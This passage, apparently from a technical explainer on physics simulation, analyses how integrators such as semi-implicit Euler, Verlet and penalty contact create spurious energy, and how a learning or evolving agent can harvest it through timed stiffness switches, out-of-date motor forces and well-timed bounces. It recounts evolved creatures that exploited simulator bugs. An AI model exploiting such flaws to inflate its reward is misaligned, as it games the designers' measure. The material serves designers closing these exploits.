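When the agent switches between stiffnesses a and b, each switch changes half this quantity by the energy the agent supplies times 1 − h²(a + b)/4. This factor is the same in both directions, so if the mass returns to its starting state, the net energy supplied must be zero, unless a + b = 4/h² and the factor vanishes. For a 1 kg mass and a step of 0.01 s, the two stiffnesses would have to add up to 40,000 N/m, which a designer can prevent by limiting the stiffness.

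With a third stiffness, the factor differs from one pair to another. The agent is like a traveller who changes money through three currencies at slightly inconsistent rates and ends up with more than they started with. Over a closed cycle it receives

(h²/8) × the sum over all swings of k² × (x² at the end − x² at the start).

The formula follows from the conserved quantity. During each swing, v² changes by −k(1 − h²k/4) times the change in x². Over a closed cycle, these changes in v² add up to zero, and the agent's income equals the integrator's contribution. Eliminating v² leaves only the h² term.

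The next cycle, also an illustrative calculation, uses stiffnesses of 1, 2 and 3. Its entries leave out corrections of order h².

| Stiffness during the swing | x², start to end | v², start to end | k² × change in x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 5 | −8 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 5 to 2 | 9 |

The last column adds up to 2, so the agent gains about h²/4, or 0.000025 joules with a step of 0.01 s. This is about 1,200 times less than in the semi-implicit example. If the agent ran the cycle in the opposite order, it would lose the same amount.

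A joint with continuously adjustable stiffness offers far more than three settings. Velocity Verlet greatly reduces the energy the agent gains from simulation error in each cycle, and a higher-order symplectic method would usually reduce it further, but being symplectic doesn't make the gain zero. Preventing it entirely requires an integrator that balances energy exactly at every step, including the steps at which the agent acts.

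### How the simulator's clock does work

The energy comes from the way a simulator applies forces. *On the Nonlinear Stability of Symplectic Integrators* (McLachlan, Perlmutter and Quispel, 2001) describes a symplectic step as almost exactly the motion of a system with a fixed modified Hamiltonian, and exactly the motion of a system whose Hamiltonian varies with time.

In the second description, a mass on a spring simulated with semi-implicit Euler coasts freely between clock ticks. At each tick it receives an instantaneous impulse of −hkx, which replaces the pull a real spring would exert over the whole step. Rauch and Holman (1998), in *Dynamical Chaos in the Wisdom-Holman Integrator*, describe simulated orbits the same way and compare the impulses to a satellite's engine firing in short, regular bursts.

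Such a system need not conserve energy, because something outside it, in a simulator the clock, switches the force on and off. When the stiffness stays fixed, the impulses speed the mass up and slow it down by equal amounts over time. An agent can upset that balance by timing its changes in stiffness relative to the clock's ticks.

In the two-stiffness example, all the energy gained comes from the half-step mismatch between the positions and velocities that semi-implicit Euler stores. Each impulse represents the spring's pull over a full step centred on the tick. The agent switches the stiffness just before the tick, so the new stiffness applies to the whole impulse, including the half that represents time already past. The agent supplies the energy for a switch at the tick, but the spring in effect changes half a step earlier.

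Half a step before each switch, the mass was at x = 1.005, where changing the stiffness would change the spring's energy by about 1.515 joules. The agent supplies only 1.500 joules when it stiffens the spring, because the mass has since moved inwards, and receives 1.530 joules when it softens the spring, because the mass has since moved outwards. Velocity Verlet splits each impulse into two halves and has the agent change the stiffness between them, which removes the mismatch and leaves only the smaller h² effect.

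A designer could also repair the two-stiffness example by changing how the program calculates the energy each switch adds. If xₙ₋₁ is the previous position, Q equals v² + kxₙxₙ₋₁. A program that counted ½Δk xₙxₙ₋₁ for each switch, instead of ½Δk xₙ², would match the change in Q/2 exactly, and no cycle could yield free energy. But this requires a simple formula for the invariant, which a jointed robot generally doesn't have.

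Changing the time step has a similar effect to changing the stiffness, and it may take no energy from the agent. *Symplectic integrators with adaptive time steps* (2011) cites earlier work on how variable steps destabilise Verlet methods. Velocity Verlet's conserved quantity implies that a 5 Hz vibration gains about 21 percent more energy per second, without a motor, if the steps are 0.005 s while the mass moves inwards and 0.01 s while it moves outwards. An agent could exploit an adaptive simulator this way if its own movements triggered the changes in step size.

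### Resonance between the motion and the time step

The clock can also add energy without any switching if its ticks are regularly timed relative to the motion. A parent adds energy to a swing in the same way, by pushing at the right moment in each cycle.

Programmers of molecular simulations ran into this problem when they tried to save computation. The bonds between atoms vibrate quickly, while the forces between distant atoms change slowly and take longer to calculate. A multiple-time-step method updates the fast forces often and applies the slow ones as larger, less frequent impulses. *Dynamical Multiple-Timestepping Methods for Overcoming the Half-Period Time Step Barrier* (Chin, 2003) describes an instability that appears when the long step reaches half the period of the fastest vibration.

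Half a period is enough because the position, velocity and slow force have all reversed by then, so the next impulse changes the energy in the same direction as the last one.

*Some New Symplectic Multiple Timestepping Methods for Multiscale Molecular Dynamics Models* (2015) gives a simple case in which two ordinary springs act on a unit mass, one with a fast force of −π²x and the other with a slow force of −(π/5)²x. The fast vibration has a period of 2, and instability occurs when the long step is near any whole number. For the standard version of the method, with the fast motion solved exactly, the first unstable range runs from about 0.96 to 1. In that range, the vibration's amplitude can grow by about 6 percent per long step, even though the method is symplectic.

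Leimkuhler, Margul and Tuckerman (2013) report in *Stochastic, resonance-free multiple time-step algorithm for molecular dynamics* that resonance limits the long step to about 5 or 6 femtoseconds in detailed models of biological molecules. They reached 100 femtoseconds by adding random forces and a cap on each coordinate's kinetic energy. The cap stops energy from building up in any one vibration. However, they wanted to sample the shapes that a molecule takes, and the same cap would distort a robot's movements.

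Resonance can also occur with a single time step when the spring isn't perfectly linear. *Comparison of integrators for the Fermi-Pasta-Ulam problem* (McLachlan and O'Neale, 2007) examines the implicit midpoint rule, a symplectic method that is stable for a linear spring at any step size. If the force has a term in x², the rule has an unstable resonance at hω = 2√3, where each vibration takes exactly three steps. For semi-implicit Euler, three steps per vibration corresponds to hω = √3. With a step of 0.01 s that is about 27.6 Hz, below the 32 Hz at which a linear spring becomes unstable, so a designer who checked only the linear limit could miss it.

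These resonances can be narrow. McLachlan and O'Neale simulated a chain of stiff and soft springs with time steps of 0.040, 0.0419 and 0.044, and the energy error grew without limit only at 0.0419, the resonant value. Their method for that run wasn't symplectic, so it isn't evidence of how a symplectic method behaves. An evolving body can reach a resonance by changing its frequency.

McLachlan, Perlmutter and Quispel found a less predictable failure in the Hénon-Heiles system, a standard test problem in which a mass moves in two dimensions. Linear analysis of its balance points suggests that leapfrog, another name for Störmer-Verlet, should remain stable up to a step of at least 1.15, and the midpoint rule at any step. In practice both failed at about 0.9. They think this is probably because the time-dependent part of the motion is too large to neglect at such long steps, so the modified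 Hamiltonian no longer describes the simulation.

Resonance can make a simulated body escape its orbit. Rauch and Holman simulated a small object on a very elongated orbit with a weak, constant extra force, like a satellite with a thruster that never switches off. The true object stays in orbit forever, but the simulated object's energy wandered at random until it escaped to infinity, even with 1,000 steps per orbit. Its orbit had gradually become so elongated that the steps could no longer follow the brief pass near the centre.

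They traced the wandering to many overlapping resonances between the time step and the orbital period. An isolated resonance could instead keep the orbit stable. The method was also generally stable when the step was short enough to follow the closest pass, the most violent part of the motion.

### Motors that hold their torque between updates

A real robot's computer also works in discrete steps. It reads the joint angles, calculates the motor torques and holds them constant until the next update. Holding the torques constant can add energy to the robot even if its motion between updates follows exact physics.

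Take a motor that imitates a spring by applying a force of −Kx, where x is the position at the last update. As the mass moves outwards, the force is out of date and slightly too weak to slow it properly. On the way back in, the force is slightly too strong. With an update every T seconds and exact motion in between, the energy of a mass m grows on average by a factor of

1 + KT²/(2m)

per update. If the imitation spring would make a 1 kg mass vibrate at 5 Hz, and the computer updates it 100 times a second, the energy grows about 120-fold in one second.

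The motor supplies all of this energy, so none of it is spurious. A meter on the motor's power supply would record it. A physical robot with the same controller and update rate would shake the same way, so a better integrator should reproduce the shaking.

Engineers who build haptic devices, which let a person feel virtual objects through a motorised handle, know the effect as a virtual wall that buzzes when touched. They try to make such devices passive, meaning that a user who starts from rest can never get more energy out than they have put in. Colgate and Schenkel (1994), in *Passivity of a class of sampled-data systems*, derived the condition for a device with one direction of motion. Its physical damping b must satisfy

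b > (T/2) × Re[(1 − e^(−jωT)) H(e^(jωT))] / (1 − cos ωT)

at every angular frequency ω from 0 to π/T. H describes how the controller turns measured positions into forces at each frequency, j is the square root of −1, and Re means the real part.

The condition becomes much simpler for common controllers:

| Controller | Physical damping required |
|---|---|
| Imitation spring, stiffness K | b > KT/2 |
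| The same spring, with one update of delay | b > 3KT/2 |
| Imitation spring and damper, with damping B calculated from the last two positions | b > KT/2 + \|B\| |

For the 5 Hz spring, b must exceed about 4.9 N s/m at 100 updates per second, but only 0.49 N s/m at 1,000. Adding imitation damping raises this minimum, because at high frequencies the out-of-date damping force can push in the direction of motion.

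Roberts, Moore and Colgate (2024), in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound*, rigorously proved a step that the original derivation had not justified, and found a simpler form of the condition that makes delays easier to analyse. The condition also guarantees passivity for a one-sided virtual wall, which pushes but never pulls. *A novel theory for sampled data system passivity* instead connects the discrete controller to the continuous device in a way that keeps the whole system passive at any update rate.

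A simulator can hide the shaking that these conditions are meant to prevent. When semi-implicit Euler moves a mass under a force F that stays constant for the step, the mass gains F²h²/(2m) less energy than the force supplies. If the program updates the motor at every time step, this loss cancels the energy that the imitation spring adds on average. The simulated mass then vibrates within a fixed band, while a real mass with the same motor update rate would shake harder and harder. Running ten physics steps per motor update reduces the loss to about a tenth, so the simulation shows most of the true growth.

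Reversing the motor's force turns this error into a source of free energy. Suppose a 1 kg mass is attached to a physical spring of stiffness 4 N/m, and a motor pushes it away from the centre with a force of 3x, updated at every step of 0.01 s. Under semi-implicit Euler the two forces act like a single spring of stiffness 1 N/m, so the mass vibrates forever and its energy stays within its band. The motor's force is always slightly out of date, so it is too weak when the motor drives the mass outwards and too strong when the motor brakes it on the way in. The motor therefore absorbs more energy than it delivers.

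If the program calculates motor work as force times distance moved, a vibration with an amplitude of 1 m gives the motor about 0.0075 joules every second, indefinitely. In exact physics, that energy would come from the mass, and the vibration would die away. To collect it, the agent only has to apply a force proportional to position, with no special timing. A reward function that subtracts motor work would therefore reward the agent for vibrating in place.

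## Integrators that balance energy exactly at every step

A symplectic simulator keeps its energy error small only while the body moves passively. An agent that switches a spring or times a motor can repeatedly gain energy from the error. Another family of integrators gives up the symplectic property and instead makes the change in stored energy at each step equal the work supplied minus the energy lost to friction and drag, whatever the agent does and however long the step.

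### The discrete gradient

In exact physics, the energy H changes at a rate equal to its gradient (its slope in every direction) multiplied by the rate at which the state moves. The slopes change over a finite step, so multiplying the gradient at any one point by the change in state usually gives the wrong change in energy. A discrete gradient is a substitute for the gradient that always gives the correct change in energy.

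Let z list all the positions and momenta at the start of a step, and z′ the same quantities at the end. A discrete gradient g(z, z′) satisfies two conditions:

g(z, z′)·(z′ − z) = H(z′) − H(z),
g(z, z) = ∇H(z).

The first makes g account for the whole energy difference between any two states. The second makes g approach the ordinary gradient as the step shrinks, so the method still approximates the right equations of motion.

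With one variable, the only possible choice is the difference quotient, the change in energy divided by the change in the variable. With several variables there are many choices. A common one is

g = ∇H(z̄) + [H(z′) − H(z) − ∇H(z̄)·(z′ − z)] (z′ − z)/|z′ − z|²,

where z̄ is the point halfway between z and z′. The formula starts from the gradient at the midpoint and adds just enough along the direction of travel to correct the energy. Kinon, Morandin and Schulze (2025), in *Discrete gradient methods for port-Hamiltonian differential-algebraic equations*, credit it to Gonzalez (1996). Celledoni and Høiseth (2017), in *Energy-Preserving and Passivity-Consistent Numerical Discretization of Port-Hamiltonian Systems*, instead average the ordinary gradient along the straight line from z to z′.

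For a mass on a spring, both choices give the implicit midpoint rule:

v′ = v − h(k/m)(x + x′)/2,
x′ = x + h(v + v′)/2.

### The energy balance of one step

The proof uses port-Hamiltonian form, a way of writing a model in terms of stored energy and the power that flows in and out:

ż = (J − R)∇H + Bu, y = Bᵀ∇H.

Here u lists the agent's forces and torques, and B specifies where they act. The output y lists the matching velocities, so y·u is the power the agent supplies. J moves energy within the body without creating any, so aᵀJa = 0 for every vector a. R describes friction and drag, and aᵀRa is never negative.

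The discrete-gradient method replaces ∇H with g in both equations:

z′ − z = h[(J − R)g + Bu], y = Bᵀg.

Now multiply both sides of the step by g. By the first condition, the left side becomes the exact change in stored energy. On the right, the J term vanishes, leaving

H(z′) − H(z) = h y·u − h gᵀRg.

The first term on the right is the actuator work W, and the second is the energy D lost to friction and drag. Spurious energy is therefore zero at every step. The derivation doesn't assume that h is small, that successive steps have the same length, or that u follows any particular rule. The balance therefore holds even if the agent uses out-of-date sensor readings, reverses its motors at every step or triggers changes in step size. Resonance with the simulator's clock can't add energy either.

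The identity would also hold if a method overstated the work and the losses by the same amount. *Energy-Consistent Splitting and Decomposition Approaches for Coupled port-Hamiltonian ODEs* (2026) deals with this by proving that, for second-order discrete gradients, the supplied and dissipated energies are each accurate to second order.

Celledoni and Høiseth tested the balance on a spinning rigid body with principal moments of 1, 2 and 3, steered by a feedback torque. With a time step of 0.5, the change in energy matched the work to machine precision.

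No Runge-Kutta method can balance energy exactly for every Hamiltonian. The proof uses a system in which one variable advances at a constant rate and the other accumulates a force f as it does. Balancing the energy then requires the exact integral of f over the step. A Runge-Kutta method samples f at a fixed number of points, and no fixed set of samples can integrate every function exactly. RK4 can make the imbalance very small, but a search can still look for motions that gain energy from it.

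### Why switching the spring no longer pays

If the agent can change a parameter a of the body, such as a spring's stiffness, the energy change over a step and a switch splits into two parts:

H(z′, a′) − H(z, a) = [H(z′, a) − H(z, a)] + [H(z′, a′) − H(z′, a)].

The first bracket is the energy change from motion at a fixed parameter, which the proof covers. The second is the energy change from the switch, which the program counts as energy supplied by the agent. If the agent only switches the spring, the first bracket is zero at every step, so the agent's net energy input over a whole run equals the final stored energy minus the initial stored energy. If the mass and the spring return to their starting state, that net input is exactly zero for any number of stiffnesses and any sequence of step sizes.

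Under this method, the earlier cycle between stiffnesses of 1 and 4 N/m can't return the mass to its starting state. The agent again stiffens the spring at x = 1 m, with the mass moving inwards at 1 m/s, doing 1.5 joules of work. If it softens the spring at x = 1.01 m, it still gets back 1.53015 joules. But the mass now reaches that point at 0.959 m/s instead of 1 m/s, and it returns to x = 1 m at 0.969 m/s. The agent's net gain of 0.03015 joules came from the mass's kinetic energy, as it would in exact physics.

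The method also removes the free energy from the earlier motor that pushed a vibrating mass away from the centre with an out-of-date force. Under the midpoint rule, the motor collects energy at the same initial rate as before, but that energy now comes from the vibration, which loses about 1.5 percent of its energy per second.

### What the program has to get right

The program must measure the agent's work with y, the velocity the method itself uses. For a motor at a joint, h times y is the change in joint angle, so the work is torque times the angle moved.

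Other formulas can make the exploit possible again. Suppose the program multiplies the force by the velocity at the start of the step. A motor pushes a resting 1 kg mass with 10 N for one step of 0.01 s, then with −10 N for the next. It puts in 0.005 joules during the first step and takes the same amount back out during the second. The program records zero for the first step and −0.01 joules for the second, so the agent earns credit for absorbing energy from a mass that started and finished at rest. Repeating this would earn it half a joule of credit per second.

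The J that the program computes must also stay antisymmetric, and the R it computes must never add energy. Both can vary with the state, and the program can evaluate them at the midpoint. *Port-Hamiltonian multibody dynamics* (2026) notes that its power balance holds wherever the program evaluates J, provided the gradient of H is evaluated at the midpoint. That method assumes the energy is at most quadratic in the state, in which case the midpoint gradient is already a discrete gradient. A robot's energy, written in joint angles and momenta, isn't quadratic because its inertia varies with its pose, so the integrator needs a true discrete gradient.

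The same work shows that connecting two subsystems and then discretising them gives the same result as discretising them first and then connecting them. Exactly as much power enters one subsystem as leaves the other. A designer can therefore build a motor, a body and a drag model separately, and connecting them will not add or remove energy.

Joints need similar care when the simulator stores every body's position separately and holds the bodies together with constraints. Let c(q) = 0 be the condition that the parts stay attached. A discrete Jacobian, which Kinon and colleagues take from McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux (1999), is a matrix C with the property

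C(q, q′)(q′ − q) = c(q′) − c(q).

If the parts are attached at the start and end of the step, the right side is zero, so a joint force of the form Cᵀλ does no work, whatever its strength λ.

Kinon and colleagues tested a discrete-gradient method on a constrained multibody system with viscous damping. At each step, the energy lost matched the dissipated work to numerical precision, and the position constraints held. A standard midpoint scheme didn't balance the energy, and with longer steps it occasionally increased the total energy, which should only have decreased.

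### How much energy the solver can leak

The unknown state z′ appears on both sides of the step, so the program has to find it by iteration, and it stops before the equations hold exactly. Let the residual r be the amount by which they fail:

r = z′ − z − h[(J − R)g + Bu].

Repeating the proof with this term included gives

spurious energy in one step = g·r.

If the solver keeps the size of r below ε, and the size of g never exceeds G, the leak over N steps is at most NGε. Suppose the only residual is an error of up to 10⁻⁵ kg m/s in the momentum of one part, which never moves faster than 10 m/s. Each step can then leak up to 10⁻⁴ joules. Over ten seconds at 100 steps per second, the total could reach 0.1 joules. With a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ kg m/s, the total could reach only 10⁻⁶ joules.

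The worst-case bound is safer than an estimate that assumes random errors, which would largely cancel and produce a much smaller total. A solver that stops early can err in the same direction whenever the body repeats a movement, and a search will favour movements in which that direction helps. Because G rises with speed, a designer can also run the solver until g·r itself is small enough, which limits the energy leak directly.

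Even an integrator proven to balance energy exactly is subject to rounding error. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, rounding a total energy of 1,000 joules causes an error of roughly 10⁻¹³ joules, so a million such errors in the same direction would add up to about 10⁻⁷ joules. In single precision, which keeps about seven digits, they would add up to roughly 60 joules, which an agent could exploit.

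Sometimes the solver finds no solution. In Kinon and colleagues' test, the discrete-gradient method gave physically meaningful results up to a step size of 0.25, but neither it nor the midpoint scheme converged at 0.4 or above. If a simulator accepts the last iterate anyway, the bound no longer applies, and an agent could learn to seek states where the solver fails. The program should instead retry with a shorter step, which the energy balance allows, or end the trial.

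### Why the method can't also be symplectic

Ge and Marsden showed that an integrator cannot, in general, both conserve energy exactly and be symplectic. *On the Existence of Energy-Preserving Symplectic Integrators Based upon Gauss Collocation Formulae* (Brugnano, Iavernaro and Trigiante, 2010) quotes their result that a symplectic method that conserves H exactly reproduces the exact motion "up to a reparametrization of time". The simulated body would follow the true path, though perhaps at the wrong speed.

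The result applies to fixed time steps and to an unpowered system whose Hamiltonian doesn't depend on time. The system must also conserve only its energy and functions of its energy. *Vakonomic Fluids* (2026) states this last condition and outlines the argument. A symplectic step follows the motion of some modified Hamiltonian H̃. If the step conserves H exactly, then the exact motion under H also conserves H̃. H̃ must therefore be a function of H, since that motion conserves nothing else. Motion under a function of H follows the same paths as motion under H and differs only in timing.

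For a single spring, the implicit midpoint rule is an example of the exception. It is symplectic and conserves the spring's energy exactly, so its states lie on the true ellipse, but they move around it too slowly. For two unconnected springs, the rule is still symplectic and still conserves the total energy exactly, but it slows the two vibrations by different fractions, so no single rescaling of time reproduces the true motion. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because each spring conserves its own energy separately, which the extra condition rules out.

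For most robots, an integrator that conserves both energy and area would have to trace the exact path, which amounts to solving the equations of motion. *A Non-Existence Result for Hamiltonian Integrators* builds on Ge and Marsden's result to prove that no general-purpose integrator conserves both, even for systems with one position and one momentum.

*Energy and quadratic invariants preserving integrators of Gaussian type* (2010) describes a family of integrators with a parameter that is adjusted at each step to conserve energy. The map is symplectic only if the parameter stays fixed, and a value that conserves energy from one starting state generally fails to do so from another.

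Other researchers vary the time step to conserve energy. *Adaptive Hamiltonian Variational Integrators and Symplectic Accelerated Optimization* (2017) explains that such a method preserves a symplectic structure in a larger space that includes time and energy. Shibberu, in *Is Symplectic-Energy-Momentum Integration Well-Posed?*, argues that the theorem still applies, because a variable-step method becomes a fixed-step method in that larger space.

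Giving up the symplectic property matters less for a powered body, because the long-time energy theorem doesn't apply to it. Losing momentum conservation is more serious, and a designer has to protect it separately.

### Correct energy with the wrong momentum

The way to balance energy that needs the least computation is to take an ordinary step, compare the body's energy with what it should be, and adjust the state to remove the difference. This adjustment can let a body propel itself through empty space.

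Suppose a floating creature has two parts, of 1 kg and 3 kg, that fly apart at 3 m/s and 1 m/s, so their momenta of +3 and −3 kg m/s cancel. Their kinetic energy is 6 joules but should be 5.9, and the program corrects it with the smallest possible change to the momenta. That change is proportional to each part's velocity, so it takes about 0.03 kg m/s from the lighter part and only 0.01 from the heavier one. The creature now has the right energy, but its total momentum is −0.02 kg m/s and it drifts at 5 millimetres per second. An agent could swim through a vacuum if it found strokes in which these corrections kept pushing it the same way.

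Gonzalez's formula has the same weakness if the program applies it directly to a list of all positions and momenta. Its correction term adds a force on each part in proportion to that part's displacement. When a nonlinear spring connects unequal masses, those forces generally don't cancel.

Energy-momentum methods avoid this by applying the discrete gradient to the distance between two bodies instead of to their separate positions. Let s be the vector from one body to the other at the start of the step, s′ the same vector at the end, and r and r′ their lengths. If U(r) is the energy stored in the spring, the force on the body at the tip of s is

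F = −(s + s′) [U(r′) − U(r)]/(r′² − r²),

and the other body receives −F. When r′ = r, the fraction takes its limiting value, U′(r)/(2r). Positions move with the average of the old and new velocities, as in the midpoint rule.

The work this force does is F·(s′ − s). Since (s + s′)·(s′ − s) equals r′² − r², the work is exactly U(r) − U(r′), so the bodies gain the energy that the spring loses. The two forces are equal and opposite, which keeps total linear momentum constant. They also point along the average of s and s′, so they exert no net torque at the step's midpoint positions, and angular momentum stays constant. All three results hold at any step size, up to solver error.

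Modin and Söderlind add that energy-momentum methods can, under suitable conditions, exactly preserve relative equilibria, such as the steady circling of two bodies joined by a stretched spring. They also note the drawback that these methods are fully implicit.

### Variational integrators with control forces

A variational integrator with control forces keeps an exact account of momentum but only an approximate account of energy. Let A(qₙ, qₙ₊₁) again be the estimated action of one step. Ober-Blöbaum and colleagues divide the effect of the control force during each step into two impulses, f⁻ at the starting position and f⁺ at the final position. The rule for the next positions becomes

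∂A(qₙ₋₁, qₙ)/∂qₙ + ∂A(qₙ, qₙ₊₁)/∂qₙ + f⁺ₙ₋₁ + f⁻ₙ = 0.

The impulses enter the momentum equation directly, so momentum balances exactly. In the calculations, each impulse is half the time step multiplied by the force at the midpoint.

For a mass in a potential V(x), this midpoint version creates spurious energy of about

V‴(x̄)(Δx)³/24

in each step, where x̄ is the midpoint position, Δx is the distance moved, and V‴, the third derivative, measures how the stiffness varies with position. The error is zero for an ordinary spring. For a spring with a restoring force of −x³, it is x̄(Δx)³/4, which is positive when the mass moves outwards and negative when it moves inwards.

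An agent can exploit this by moving the mass outwards quickly and inwards slowly. Suppose its motor drives the mass from 0 to 1 m at 10 m/s and back at 1 m/s, with a step of 0.01 s. If we ignore the turns, the integrator adds 0.00125 joules on the way out and removes about 0.00001 joules on the way back, so the agent gains the difference on every round trip. With a discrete-gradient method, the agent would gain no energy this way.

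Ober-Blöbaum and colleagues tested the momentum account on a satellite moving between circular orbits and a two-link arm swinging from hanging to upright in one second. In both tests, the control forces (and, for the arm, gravity) accounted for the change in angular momentum to numerical accuracy. A midpoint method that used velocities instead of momenta didn't achieve this. The researchers minimised the squared control force and didn't compare motor work with the change in energy, so the tests don't show whether an agent could gain energy.

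Howell and colleagues measured energy in Dojo, which uses a variational integrator. They followed the floating astronaut for 100 seconds after its one second of random motor commands. The energy oscillated without drifting, within limits that narrowed as the time step shrank, while MuJoCo's drifted in every scenario. The symplectic energy theorem predicts this bounded oscillation for an unpowered body. The test measured energy only after the motors had stopped, so it couldn't detect energy that an agent might gain by choosing motor commands.

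### What the better balance costs

Semi-implicit Euler calculates the forces once per step. An implicit method calculates them at every solver iteration, and usually also has to solve a set of linear equations each time. Howell and colleagues used Dojo to simulate the Atlas humanoid, with 31 bodies and 36 actuated degrees of freedom, in real time at 65 steps per second on a laptop processor, in a test that included contact with the floor. They expect Dojo to continue to need more computation than MuJoCo, and they can't guarantee that its solver will converge.

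Longer steps offset some of the extra computation. Howell and colleagues trained a simulated half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant" in Dojo with a step of 0.05 s, where MuJoCo needed 0.01 s to remain stable. But when the step is five times as long, the band within which a second-order method's energy oscillates widens roughly 25-fold, and an agent could exploit the wider band. A discrete-gradient method has no such band, so a longer step makes it less accurate but doesn't upset its energy balance.

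In optimal control, where a program solves for a whole movement at once, Ober-Blöbaum and colleagues' variational method needed about three-fifths as many variables as the standard alternative for the satellite and two-thirds as many for the arm. The solver also needed correspondingly fewer iterations.

### Exact energy with the wrong motion

An integrator can keep a body's energy exactly right and still put the body in the wrong place. With a step of 0.01 s, the implicit midpoint rule simulates a 5 Hz vibration at about 4.96 Hz, so after 12 seconds the mass is half a cycle behind its true position. Semi-implicit Euler gets the energy wrong but takes twice as long to build up the same amount of timing error.

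The error is larger for the stiffening spring released at x = 15 m, whose energy jumped almost sevenfold under semi-implicit Euler. With the same step of 0.1 s, a discrete-gradient method keeps the energy at its initial 12,656 joules, but after one step it puts the mass at about 7.3 m when it should be at about 3.8 m.

Better energy balance can still improve the motion. Celledoni and Høiseth simulated a pendulum that started with enough energy to turn full circles and was slowed by a weak controller. With a step of 0.5, their discrete-gradient method gave a result that was hard to distinguish from the exact solution. The implicit midpoint rule and a second-order Runge-Kutta method gave the wrong number of full turns before the pendulum began to settle.

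For a swimmer, the wrong motion can be an exploit in its own right. Under the midpoint rule, drag multiplies a paddle's velocity by

(1 − hc/(2m))/(1 + hc/(2m))

at each step. This factor always lies between −1 and 1, so drag never adds energy. But when hc/m is 10, the factor is about −0.67, and the water throws the paddle back at two-thirds of its original speed. As with explicit drag, the swimmer gets more thrust than real water could give it, even though the energy balance is now exact.

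A designer can prevent this by treating drag separately. *Operator splitting for port-Hamiltonian systems* (2023) divides each step into an energy-conserving part and parts that can only lose energy. It uses discrete gradients for all of them. For drag, a program could instead use the earlier remedy of calculating it from the new velocity, and count the kinetic energy lost in the drag parts as D.

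## Contact, penetration and the choice of time step

A discrete-gradient method balances energy exactly for forces from stored energy, motors or drag. Many simulators instead handle contact by letting a body sink slightly into the ground, then pushing it out or resetting its velocity. The energy this adds may not match the energy the body lost on the way in.

### Three recorded failures

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computation, their simulator estimated how long a time step each robot could tolerate, giving shorter steps to robots with more cells because it treated them as less stable. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution exploited this rule by shrinking the robots to only a few cells, which gave them long steps. The bottom cells could then sink into the ground between steps before the simulator detected a collision. When it detected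 the overlap, it pushed the cells out, which gave the robot free energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the time-step rule to reduce penetration. The extra damping removes false energy after the simulator has created it, while the other two changes prevent the long time steps that allow penetration. Lehman and colleagues don't name the simulator's integrator or give a formula for the force that pushes a robot back out of the ground.

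Sims's jumpers exploited a bug in the code for detecting and responding to collisions. When a creature brought the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the collision response threw it into the air. Sims patched the bug, but no account describes the patch.

Corners are difficult for any collision code because, as *Asynchronous Variational Contact Mechanics* (Vouga, Harmon and colleagues, 2010) points out, there is no straightforward way to define the direction of contact or the depth of penetration where surfaces aren't smooth. An error in either could have made the push far too strong. Equal and opposite forces between two parts can't lift a creature's centre of mass, but they can drive one part against the ground, which then pushes the whole creature up. The jump therefore doesn't show whether Sims's code created momentum as well as energy.

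Taylor and Massey evolved creatures in a commercial physics engine, MathEngine, generally with a time step of 0.05 s, which is longer than the steps of Sims's published simulator. MathEngine held the body parts together by solving for the joint forces at every step. Some creatures evolved movements so violent that the solver failed to find a solution. The integrator then produced wrong velocities, and the parts flew off in random directions.

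Taylor and Massey tried to limit the forces on the joints, but some creatures still exploded. They then ended any trial in which the number of warnings from the engine passed a threshold or parts reached very high speeds. They don't report that an exploding creature ever won a high score, so the explosions may have been a by-product of evolving violent movement rather than an exploit. Thomas Ray, who used the same engine and chose creatures by eye, deliberately kept some whose parts flew apart and then came back together.

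### One bounce on a springy floor

This example is an illustrative calculation, not a published experiment. A 1 kg mass moves towards a floor at 1 m/s, without gravity, friction or damping. The floor is a penalty contact, a spring of stiffness 5,000 N/m that pushes only while the mass is below the surface. In exact physics, the mass leaves at 1 m/s.

The simulator uses semi-implicit Euler, which updates velocity before position, with a time step of 0.01 s. The mass travels 10 mm per step, so it may have penetrated by up to 10 mm when the program first detects contact. If the penetration is 10 mm, the bounce goes as follows, with upward velocities positive.

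| Step | Depth before the step (mm) | Change in velocity (m/s) | New velocity (m/s) | New depth (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | +0.75 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | +0.625 | 0.875 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 3.75 | +0.1875 | 1.0625 | Clear of the floor |

The mass leaves at 1.0625 m/s with 13 percent more kinetic energy than it had on arrival. If the program first detects the mass 5 mm deep, the mass leaves at 0.969 m/s and has lost 6 percent of its kinetic energy.

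| Depth at first detection (mm) | Departure speed (m/s) | Change in kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.028 | +6% |
| 2 | 0.994 | −1% |
| 3.5 | 0.942 | −11% |
| 5 | 0.969 | −6% |
| 7.5 | 1.016 | +3% |
| 10 | 1.0625 | +13% |

The gain comes from the last push. In the first table, the mass clears the floor about a third of the way through step 4, but the floor's push counts for the whole step. A similar error on arrival takes energy away. Let d be the depth at which the program first detects the mass, and z the height at which it first finds the mass clear of the floor. The conserved quantity Q of semi-implicit Euler then gives

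v_out² = v_in² − (k/m)d(hv_in − d) + (k/m)z(hv_out − z).

The arrival term can only remove energy, and the departure term can only add it. Which term is larger depends on when in the time step the arrival occurs.

The integrator is symplectic throughout because the floor's force depends only on position. But the stiffness jumps from zero to 5,000 N/m at the surface, so the Hamiltonian isn't analytic and the long-time energy theorem doesn't apply.

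If the mass arrives at random moments, the gains and losses nearly cancel, leaving an average energy gain of about 0.5 percent per bounce. An agent that times its arrivals can gain 13 percent on every bounce. The percentage is the same at any speed, so ten well-timed bounces between two such floors would multiply the energy by about 3.4. A walking creature could adjust its timing by extending a foot a few millimetres earlier or later.

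*A Variational Integrator for the Discrete Element Method* (2021) follows a particle through 250 collisions between two springy walls, with no agent to time the bounces. With about 32 steps per contact, compared with only four or five for the mass in the example above, a second-order variational integrator lost only about 0.1 percent of the energy over the whole run.

Shortening the time step h lowers the limit on how much energy an agent can gain from a bounce. When hω is below 2, where ω² = k/m, the formula gives this limit as a fraction (h²ω²/4)/(1 − h²ω²/4) of the kinetic energy. The fraction is 14 percent at a step of 0.01 s and 0.13 percent at 0.001 s.

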